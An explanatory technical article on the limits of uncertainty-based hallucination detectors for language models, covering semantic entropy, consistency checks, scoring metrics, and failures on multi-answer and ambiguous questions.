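# Limits of uncertainty-based hallucination detection: ambiguity, common-sense errors and confidently learned falsehoods

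## What do entropy and consistency detectors measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce fluent text that is false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. Many detection methods use only the model's own behaviour, either how much its answers vary when a question is repeated or how much probability it gave to the words it produced. These uncertainty-based detectors are easy to set up because they need neither a search engine nor a reference answer, and they find a good share of errors. But they measure variation or probability rather than truth, so they flag correct answers when a question has several and miss false answers that the model repeats every time.

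### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product over the steps:

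$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. If a user asks again, the draws may fall differently. A setting called temperature controls how differently. Near zero, the most probable token wins almost every draw; at 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand.

How much two answers differ depends on the shape of the model's probability distribution. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compare two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi appears often in the training text, so "footballer" gets most of the probability. The training text doesn't establish the profession of a particular John Smith, so the distribution over professions is flat, and whichever one the model generates is likely to be false.

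A wrong guess tends to change from sample to sample because training made no single wrong answer more likely than the others. The chance that two independent samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If one answer has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1, two samples agree 82% of the time. If ten answers are equally likely, two samples agree 10% of the time. This argument applies only to guesses, because a false answer with probability 0.9 repeats as often as a true one with the same probability.

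*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even though the prompt is the same. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, errors that recur however the question is phrased.

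### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ nats. It is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. An obvious detector would compute the entropy of a model's possible answers to each question and flag the questions where it is high.

However, a model can word the same answer in different ways, and entropy over strings treats each wording as a separate answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three separate strings, these answers have an entropy of 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Merging the two ways of saying Paris lowers it to 0.33. Someone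 who wants to know whether the model has settled on an answer needs the entropy over meanings, which Kuhn and colleagues named semantic entropy.

The 2024 version of the algorithm, by Farquhar and colleagues, has four steps.

1. Draw $M$ answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. The study used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. A second language model makes this judgement with the question in view, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches.
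3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then divide by the total so that the group probabilities sum to 1. The study used the average log-probability per token here in place of the sum, since long answers otherwise look improbable merely for being long.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups $C_i$:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

In the second step, each answer must entail the other. "It opened on 3 May 1998" entails "It opened in 1998", but the second answer does not entail the first because it omits the day and month.

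Farquhar and colleagues offer a discrete version of semantic entropy for commercial models whose token probabilities are not available. It replaces the probability of each group of answers with the group's share of the samples, $n_i / M$. This version needs only the text of the answers, and they found that it performs about as well as the original.

For the discrete version, suppose a user asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. If the model answers Canberra every time, in whatever words, the answers form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. If it answers Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is $0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 \approx 1.03$ nats. Ten different answers would give the maximum for ten samples, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats.

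This calculation uses no facts about Australia, so ten answers of "Sydney" also score 0, and a split of five, three and two scores 1.03 whichever group is right, even if none is.

The grouping step can introduce errors of its own. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The algorithm put these answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation where there was none. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a companion post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although the two differ in that context. OATML estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

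Ten is also a small number of samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the discrete estimate with a reference value from a hundred samples and found it too low on average, because a small sample misses the rarer meanings. Their correction, adapted from a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, brought the estimates closer to the reference value and improved the detection of wrong answers. Even so, they describe such scores as "indicators of semantic diversity" rather than direct measures of factual error, which seems right.

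### The other families

Semantic entropy is one of several dozen uncertainty-based detection methods. The simplest alternative, sequence probability, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a single answer and treats a low total as a warning. Variants take the average per token or give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. These methods need only one sample, but they can give a low score to a fact the model has learned well, because the model may divide its probability among many phrasings of that fact.

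SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, is a consistency-based detector for longer passages. It generates a main passage at temperature 0 and twenty more at temperature 1, then checks each sentence of the main passage against all twenty samples. In one variant, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is the fraction of samples that don't. A sentence that twelve of the twenty samples don't support scores 0.6. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages generated by OpenAI's GPT-3. Human annotators found some inaccuracy in 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

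To measure P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer from a model, placed it in a new prompt with the original question, and asked the same model whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to (A). It became more accurate on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed other answers the model had sampled for the same question. This addition makes P(True) partly a consistency check, because the list shows whether the model also gave different answers.

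Stated confidence is cruder still: the prompt asks the model for a number from 0 to 100.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output, to predict whether the answer is wrong. Researchers train it on labeled examples, so it takes more work to prepare, but it can also learn signs of error other than uncertainty.

### Scoring a detector

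Nearly every experiment on these methods uses the same two metrics. Suppose a detector has assigned a semantic entropy to each of five answers, and someone has checked which answers are correct.

| Answer | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | yes |
| B | 0.33 | yes |
| C | 0.69 | no |
| D | 1.03 | yes |
| E | 1.47 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. The two wrong answers, C and E, and the three correct ones, A, B and D, form six pairs. E ranks above all three correct answers, and C ranks above A and B but not D. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, giving an AUROC of 0.83. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

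The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, asks how much the answers improve as a system discards the most uncertain ones. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define it as

$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{unc} - AUC_{rand}}{AUC_{oracle} - AUC_{rand}}$$

Each AUC is the area under a curve that plots the quality of the remaining answers against the fraction discarded. One curve is for the detector, one is for random rejection, and one is for an oracle that always discards wrong answers first.

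In the example, accuracy starts at 60%. Discarding E raises it to 75%. Discarding D, which was correct, lowers it to 67%. Discarding C then raises it to 100%, where it stays. The oracle reaches 100% after two rejections, while random rejection stays at 60% on average. Taking the mean height of each curve as its area gives 0.80 for the detector, 0.87 for the oracle and 0.60 for random rejection, so the PRR is about 0.75.

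PRR can be used with graded quality, such as a translation score, as well as with right-or-wrong judgments. Its weakness is that papers stop the curve at different points, so their figures are not directly comparable. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first 50% of rejections, on the grounds that few real systems could discard more, while *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) goes up to 75%. In the example, stopping after two rejections changes the PRR for the same five scores to 0.39.

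Neither metric determines the threshold for flagging an answer, and both depend on the mix of errors in the test. A detector that finds only arbitrary errors will score well if most errors in the test are arbitrary.

Kang and colleagues ran many of the methods on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 mathematical word problems from GSM8K. Some of their results, as AUROC / PRR:

| Detector | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, maths |
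|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 / 0.652 | 0.699 / 0.417 | 0.813 / 0.673 | 0.735 / 0.464 |
| Weighted token probability (MARS) | 0.763 / 0.635 | 0.730 / 0.488 | 0.792 / 0.668 | 0.735 / 0.480 |
| P(True) | 0.727 / 0.485 | 0.654 / 0.307 | 0.772 / 0.509 | 0.833 / 0.636 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 / 0.547 | 0.579 / 0.234 | 0.836 / 0.740 | 0.652 / 0.369 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.850 / 0.726 | 0.815 / 0.642 | n/a | n/a |

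No training-free method scores best in every case. Stated confidence has the best score in this selection for GPT-4o-mini on trivia but the worst for the same model on mathematics. The probe has the best scores in this selection for Llama 3 8B, but the researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o-mini because that model's activations are not public. On a third test, which checks the facts in longer biographies, the probe's AUROC for Llama 3 8B was only 0.651, below semantic entropy at 0.682.

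A detector trained on one kind of question can also do worse on others. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a story.

### The 2024 study and its limits

Semantic entropy reached a wide audience in June 2024, when *Nature* published the study by Farquhar and colleagues. Its main experiment used six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The test questions, 400 from each of five datasets, covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and elementary arithmetic problems (SVAMP). Some questions came with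 reference passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few errors to study when they could see them. Each model also gave a separate low-temperature answer to each question, which was treated as its best attempt and graded by GPT-4.

Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning that it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, which does not group answers by meaning, averaged 0.691. P(True) with worked examples in the prompt averaged 0.698, and a logistic regression on the model's final activations averaged 0.687. Semantic entropy's AUROC was stable across the three model families, between 0.78 and 0.81.

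A second experiment split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. On both of the study's summary metrics, the discrete version beat P(True) and simply asking the model for its opinion, but P(True) was slightly more accurate after the system discarded the most suspect fifth of the claims.

Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because a probe that can in principle detect mistakes of every kind did worse than a method that detects only confabulations. The argument depends heavily on the quality of that one probe. In the later comparison by Kang and colleagues, a different probe beat semantic entropy on trivia and mathematics but lost to it on biographies. The models and training data were different, so this does not refute the claim, but it makes the share of errors that are arbitrary less certain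 than the 2024 result suggests.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly excluded from their study answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong, as with common misconceptions. They also excluded falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They say these errors have different causes from confabulation and need different remedies.

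The test made no such exclusion and counted every wrong answer as an error to detect. The paper therefore calls its figures a lower bound on how well semantic entropy finds confabulations. That is fair, but for a user who wants to know whether an answer is true, the relevant score is still 0.790, and it would be lower on questions where models repeat their mistakes more often.

In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford press statement that accompanied the paper, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous AI failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic".

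### What the spread contains

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation among correct answers when a question has more than one. Even a model with perfect knowledge might answer camel, scorpion and fennec fox when asked repeatedly to name a desert animal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps or errors in what the model has learned, and better training could in principle remove it. The shifting answers about sotorasib are an example of epistemic uncertainty.

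*Why Don't You Know?* notes that language does not fit this division neatly. Variety among correct answers is not random noise, and uncertainty caused by an unclear question can disappear once the asker clarifies it.

A hallucination detector should measure the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty, but semantic entropy measures the total spread of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not separate the two. Total spread overstates a model's ignorance when a question has many correct answers and understates it when the model has firmly learned something false, because a falsehood with a probability near 1 adds almost no spread.

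*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) names and tests the assumption these detectors depend on to work. In its most practical form, the consistency hypothesis is that a correct answer resembles a model's other answers to the same question more than an incorrect one does. Average similarity was higher for correct answers on all eight datasets tested, which covered question answering, summarisation and the translation of plain requests into database queries.

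This pattern is an average, so it can have many exceptions. On two of the three database datasets, it was weaker for a model trained specifically for the task than for a model without that training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such training may make wrong answers less varied.

A detector applies this average tendency to individual questions, treating an answer as probably wrong if the samples disagree and probably right if they agree. The first inference can fail when a question has several correct answers, because the samples may differ without any of them being wrong. The second fails when the model repeats the same error in every sample. Such errors are not rare. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examined questions that models had answered with hallucinations and found that the proportion whose samples all shared one meaning, and so had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, ranged from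 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

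## Why does a question with several correct answers look like a hallucination?

If a user asks a model to name one of the three things a fire needs, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. A model that gives each answer equally often has a semantic entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. That is more than the 1.03 nats of the model that answered Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. A detector with a threshold of 1.05 nats would flag the model whose answers were all correct and miss the one that was wrong half the time.

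The same thing happens with any number of answers. If a question has $N$ correct answers and a model gives each with probability $1/N$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N} \ln \frac{1}{N} = \ln N$$

Discrete semantic entropy grows with the number of correct answers, even for a model that knows them all. The Commonwealth of Nations, for example, has 56 members. A model that knew the full list and chose among them with equal probability would give about nine different countries if asked ten times to name one. Its entropy would be about 2.2 nats, compared with 2.30 for a model that invented a new country every time. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because "Ghana" and "Malta" have different meanings.

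### The two parts of total uncertainty

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, which extends their earlier paper *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of this failure and a test for it. They compare two distributions over meanings, the model's own ($p$) and that of the correct answers ($p^*$). When the question is which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, $p^*$ puts all its probability on insulin, but when it is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, $p^*$ spreads over metformin, sulfonylureas, DPP-4 inhibitors and others.

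Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which is the average of $-\ln p(y)$ when the answers $y$ come from $p^*$. It splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p(y)}_{CE(p^*,\,p)} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p^*(y)}_{H(p^*)} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y) \ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{KL(p^* \| p)}$$

$H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric uncertainty, which depends only on the question. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the epistemic uncertainty, and it is zero only when the model's distribution matches $p^*$. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this divergence as the part of a model's prediction loss that the model could still avoid.

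Tomov and colleagues estimate $p^*$ for the fire triangle as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. That distribution has an entropy of 1.09 nats. A model that matches it has the same entropy, all of it aleatoric, and zero epistemic uncertainty.

A second model answers heat with probability 0.98 and each of the other two answers with probability 0.01. Its entropy is only 0.11. Its cross-entropy is $-0.35 \ln 0.98 - 0.65 \ln 0.01 = 3.00$, and subtracting 1.09 leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 1.91. The first model is therefore far more uncertain than the second by entropy, but less uncertain by KL divergence.

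### Why the detectors work when there is one right answer

If a question has a single correct answer $y^*$, then $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic uncertainty reduces to $-\ln p(y^*)$, which depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case that together explain why entropy has done well on trivia questions.

The first is that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. A distribution with high entropy is spread out, so no answer can have a very high probability, and that includes the correct one. For $K$ possible answers and an entropy of at least $\delta$, the largest probability $\alpha$ that any answer can have is the solution of

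$$-\alpha \ln \alpha - (1-\alpha) \ln \frac{1-\alpha}{K-1} = \delta$$

With three possible answers and an entropy of at least 1 nat, $\alpha$ is 0.55. The epistemic uncertainty must therefore be at least $-\ln 0.55$, or 0.60 nats, whichever answer is right. The model's most frequent answer can still be correct, as it was for the model that answered Canberra half the time, even though that model was very uncertain.

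The guarantee is weaker in the other direction. Low entropy means that one answer has most of the probability, but that answer can be false, and the entropy is the same either way. Suppose the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, so the top answer has a probability $\gamma$ of at least 0.9. If the top answer is correct, the epistemic uncertainty is at most $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. If it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.1, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30.

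What limits the bad case is the model's average loss $\bar{L}$, meaning the average of $-\ln p(y^*)$ over all the questions. Each confident mistake adds at least 2.30 to the sum, so a model with a low average can't make many of them. The theorem turns this into a bound:

$$\Pr\big(EU \le -\ln \gamma \mid H(p) \le \delta\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p) \le \delta)}$$

Here $EU$ is the epistemic uncertainty. If 80% of the questions have an entropy below the threshold and the average loss is 0.2, at least 89% of the low-entropy answers are right. With an average loss of 1, the bound falls to 46%. With an average loss of 2, it is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

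The theorem's condition applies to the average loss over a whole set of questions, so a model can meet it while being accurate on most subjects and confidently wrong about one. If someone asks only about that subject, the average loss on their questions is high, and the bound may guarantee nothing.

### Why they fail when there are several

Both results depend on $p^*$ having all its probability on one answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no function of $p$ alone can identify the epistemic part. For any $p$, if $p^*$ equals $p$, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If $p^*$ puts all its probability on the answer least likely under $p$, the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p_{\min}$, which is at least $\ln K$ because the smallest of $K$ probabilities can't exceed $1/K$. Any score computed from $p$ alone is the same in both cases.

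For example, suppose a model's answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if all three answers are correct in those proportions, but $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61 nats, if only the third is correct. Semantic entropy is 1.03 nats in both cases. The highest probability, the gap between the top two answers and any other score computed only from these probabilities would also be the same in both cases. The proof doesn't rule out methods that use something besides $p$, such as the wording of the question or the effect of a clarification.

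Entropy could still be useful when a question has varied correct answers, if we knew how varied they were. Tomov and colleagues point out that if someone knew in advance that the correct answers were spread almost evenly, low entropy would be the warning sign instead of high entropy. But a detector usually has no information about how varied the correct answers are.

Using several models inherits the problem. The standard measure for an ensemble is mutual information, which is high when the individual models are each confident but disagree with one another:

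$$MI = H(\bar{p}) - \text{average of } H(p_\theta) \le H(\bar{p})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of one model and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all of them. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average, so when there is one right answer, a high value implies high entropy and therefore high epistemic uncertainty. With several right answers that chain breaks. Take three models, of which one always answers heat, one fuel and one oxygen. Their mutual information is $\ln 3$, the maximum, yet their average matches an even $p^*$ perfectly, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is zero. (That zero describes only the average. Each of the three models on its own never names two of the correct answers.)

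### Testing the theory

Researchers need a $p^*$ for every question to measure epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary datasets don't supply one, so Tomov and colleagues built two that do. MAQA\* comes from MAQA, a set of clear questions with several answers each. AmbigQA\* comes from AmbigQA, whose questions have several answers because they are ambiguous.

A language model reworded each question to ask for a single answer, so that "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" It also picked out a keyword. The researchers then split English Wikipedia into about 65 million short passages and searched for those containing both the keyword and a given answer. A second model checked whether each passage supported the fact, since a passage can mention Apple and Steve Jobs without stating that Jobs founded Apple.

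Each answer's probability in $p^*$ was its share of the supporting passages. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. The researchers dropped any question that had an answer with no supporting passage, which left 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*. The average entropy of $p^*$ was 1.11 nats in MAQA\* and 0.64 nats in AmbigQA\*.

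They tested three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and drew 30 answers to each question. Because epistemic uncertainty is continuous, they scored detectors by concordance, the probability that a detector gives the higher score to whichever of two questions has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe in the table uses the activations at the end of the question.

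| Model | Semantic entropy: TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* | Probe: TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
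| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

On MAQA\*, semantic entropy performs close to chance for every model. An ensemble of the three base models scored 0.85 on TriviaQA, but 0.51 on MAQA\* and 0.58 on AmbigQA\*. Scores declined steadily as the entropy of $p^*$ rose, and several detectors did worse than chance on the questions with the most varied answers. The theory predicts this, since a well-informed model should have high entropy on those questions.

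Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's concordance rose with size from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the answers and produce varied guesses, so high entropy still indicates missing knowledge. Larger models have learned more of the answers, and more of the variation in their output is among correct ones. If this pattern extends to current models, which are much larger, the failure would get worse as models learn more.

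### Does the test measure mistakes?

The second fire-triangle model, which answers heat 98% of the time, has high epistemic uncertainty by this definition, even though all three of its answers are correct. A third model, based on an example that Tomov and colleagues use to explain their calculation, answers heat 40% of the time, oxygen 40% and carbon, which is wrong, 20%. It never answers fuel, so the calculation gives fuel a nominal probability of 0.01.

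| Model | Entropy | Epistemic uncertainty (KL) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches $p^*$ | 1.09 | 0 | 0% |
| Nearly always answers heat | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Heat, oxygen and sometimes carbon | 1.05 | 1.15 | 20% |

Entropy is highest for the first model and KL is highest for the second, but only the third gives wrong answers. KL rises when a model leaves out correct answers as well as when it gives false ones, so a detector could find every false answer and still have a poor concordance score.

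Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, collapsed to zero on most questions, including questions with several correct answers. Their epistemic uncertainty was accordingly higher than that of the base models. Some of that increase must come from models that settle on one valid answer and repeat it. An entropy detector raises no false alarm in such cases, because the answers don't vary. The $\ln N$ problem is worst for models that spread their answers, and instruction tuning seems to reduce it by making answers less varied.

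Wikipedia counts may also be the wrong $p^*$. A request for one component of the fire triangle doesn't require a model to say fuel slightly more often than heat. The argument for the counts is that a model trained on ever more text should converge on the frequencies in that text, and that models do better on facts that texts mention often. The second point shows that counts predict what a model knows, not how often it should give each answer. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution even with unlimited data.

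Counting errors are a smaller worry. Two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions and nearly the same scores, and allowing for uncertainty in the counts lowered the detectors' scores further. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses both datasets and notes an advantage over the common alternative, which is to use disagreement among human annotators. That disagreement can reflect mistakes as well as real ambiguity.

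Researchers can know $p^*$ exactly only when they control how the outcomes arise. Dai and colleagues simulated such cases, including a memo about a submitted paper whose probability of acceptance is exactly 0.860. In these cases, a model reports a probability for a yes-or-no prediction, so they don't show what happens when a model samples answers to a question with several correct answers.

The result is milder when the test is predicting whether an answer is correct. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) counted an answer as correct if it matched any accepted answer, and trained a small network to predict errors from semantic entropy alone. For Qwen3 14B, the PRR was 0.641 on TriviaQA and 0.421 on AmbigQA. The signal is weaker on ambiguous questions but still well above random rejection, which scores zero. The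 datasets also differ in difficulty, so the whole gap can't be attributed to multiple answers. A later experiment controls for this better by using matched versions of the same question.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous. Tomov and colleagues treat every question in that dataset as having one right answer. When a question has more than one, a valid alternative is counted as a failure of knowledge, and a detector gets credit for giving the resulting spread of answers a high uncertainty score. Detectors' scores on TriviaQA may therefore be somewhat too high.

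None of this affects the impossibility proof, because it holds for any $p^*$ and needs no data. The near-chance scores show only that existing detectors can't rank models' departures from Wikipedia frequencies, and that failure applies only in part to finding false answers.

### Asking for the whole list

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. Its 2,042 questions cover world knowledge (642), mathematics (400) and commonsense reasoning (1,000). The study asked models to list all the answers and graded each list by precision, the share of the listed answers that were correct. It compared the results with those for single-answer questions from similar sources. The table gives the average AUROC over the three subjects. The first three rows average six open models, and the last two average five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

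| Detector | Single-answer | Multi-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 0.619 | 0.578 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 0.616 | 0.575 |
| Token entropy | 0.664 | 0.612 |
| Stated confidence | 0.624 | 0.594 |
| Agreement among five responses | 0.787 | 0.781 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that entropy and consistency remain effective when questions have several answers. The average results for consistency support this, but there are exceptions. On world-knowledge questions, its AUROC for Qwen1.5 7B fell from 0.82 to 0.62. The evidence for entropy is weaker. Its score fell slightly more than those of the other two probability measures and stayed above them only because it started higher, and 0.612 is not a strong score.

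The difference from MAQA\* comes largely from the task. A model that has learned the fire triangle may give a different component each time it is asked for one, but it should give the same three whenever it is asked for all of them. Asking for the full list leaves only one correct answer, which removes most of the aleatoric uncertainty, so disagreement between lists is again a reasonable sign that the model hasn't learned the answer.

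Some of the problem remains in the token probabilities. Yang and colleagues measured them at the first token of each answer in the list, where the model chooses which item to write next. As the number of correct answers grew, the probability of the chosen token fell, as the $\ln N$ argument predicts, but the combined probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same. Models also seem to list their answers in a habitual order, which keeps the entropy lower than it would be if each answer were equally likely to come next.

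The two studies also differ in what they count as failure, since precision ignores omissions and KL penalises them. Because both the task and the target differ, the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that asking for all the answers and comparing the lists is a simple precaution for applications that can accept a list. This will work less well for very long lists, because a model could know every item and still leave out different ones each time. Yang and colleagues included 50 questions with more than ten answers each, averaging 33.

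### Answers that nest inside one another

Two different answers can both be correct because one is a vaguer version of the other. Suppose half of a model's samples date an event to the 1920s and the other half date it to the early 20th century. The first answer entails the second but not the reverse, so semantic entropy puts them in separate groups and returns $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, even though the samples don't disagree. The false alarm over BSkyB's launch date arose this way.

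Dong, Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026), propose a remedy that keeps the information about one-way entailment. After grouping the answers by meaning, their method draws an arrow from each group to every vaguer group that it entails. The groups with no arrow pointing at them, called roots, are the most specific answers. Each root's total is its own probability plus that of every group it entails. The method rescales these totals to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. In the example, "the 1920s" is the only root, so it receives all the probability and the entropy is zero.

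A second step raises the score when the roots contradict one another. The final measure, Logical Graph Uncertainty, is

$$LGU = (1 + InS) \times IGE$$

where $IGE$ is the entropy over the roots and $InS$ is the fraction of pairs of roots that can't both be true. Suppose ten samples give 1926 four times, 1929 twice and "the 1920s" four times. Semantic entropy is 1.05. The roots are 1926, with a total of $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, and 1929, with $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$. Rescaled, these become 0.57 and 0.43, with an entropy of 0.68. The two years contradict each other, so $InS$ is 1 and the final score is 1.37. The method thus removes the false alarm for compatible answers and gives real conflict a higher score than before.

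Dong and colleagues tested it on four question sets with eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. One-way entailments appeared among the answers to 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions on average. The prompt asked for complete sentences, which probably let the samples differ more in detail. The largest gains over semantic entropy were about 0.07 in AUROC, such as the rise from 0.681 to 0.752 for Falcon 7B Instruct on real Google queries.

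The margins of error on individual scores are around 0.05, so the method's ranking first on average across all the settings is better evidence than any single score. It did not lead in every setting, though. For Qwen3 32B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.866 and the new method 0.862, a negligible difference.

Because of how its score is defined, the method can miss uncertainty about a specific answer when the other samples are vaguer. If nine samples are "the 1920s" and one is "1926", then 1926 is the only root, so it receives all the probability and the score is zero. A user given the answer 1926 would get no warning, although the other nine answers, while consistent with 1926, are poor evidence that the model has learned the exact year.

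It also doesn't solve the original problem. Heat, fuel and oxygen don't entail one another, so each is its own root. For a model that names them equally often, the score is 1.10 nats, the same as semantic entropy, if the program correctly classifies them as compatible answers to a request for one component. If the program wrongly classifies them as incompatible, the score doubles. Dong and colleagues say they are concerned with epistemic uncertainty, not the uncertainty that comes from ambiguous questions.

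## What do the scores show when the question is unclear?

"Who played Spider-Man?" is an underspecified question, because it has no proper answer until the asker says which film they mean. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a question where a model should ask for the missing detail. "Name an actor who has played Spider-Man" draws on the same facts but is a multi-answer question. It is complete as asked, and Tobey Maguire, Andrew Garfield and Tom Holland are all correct answers.

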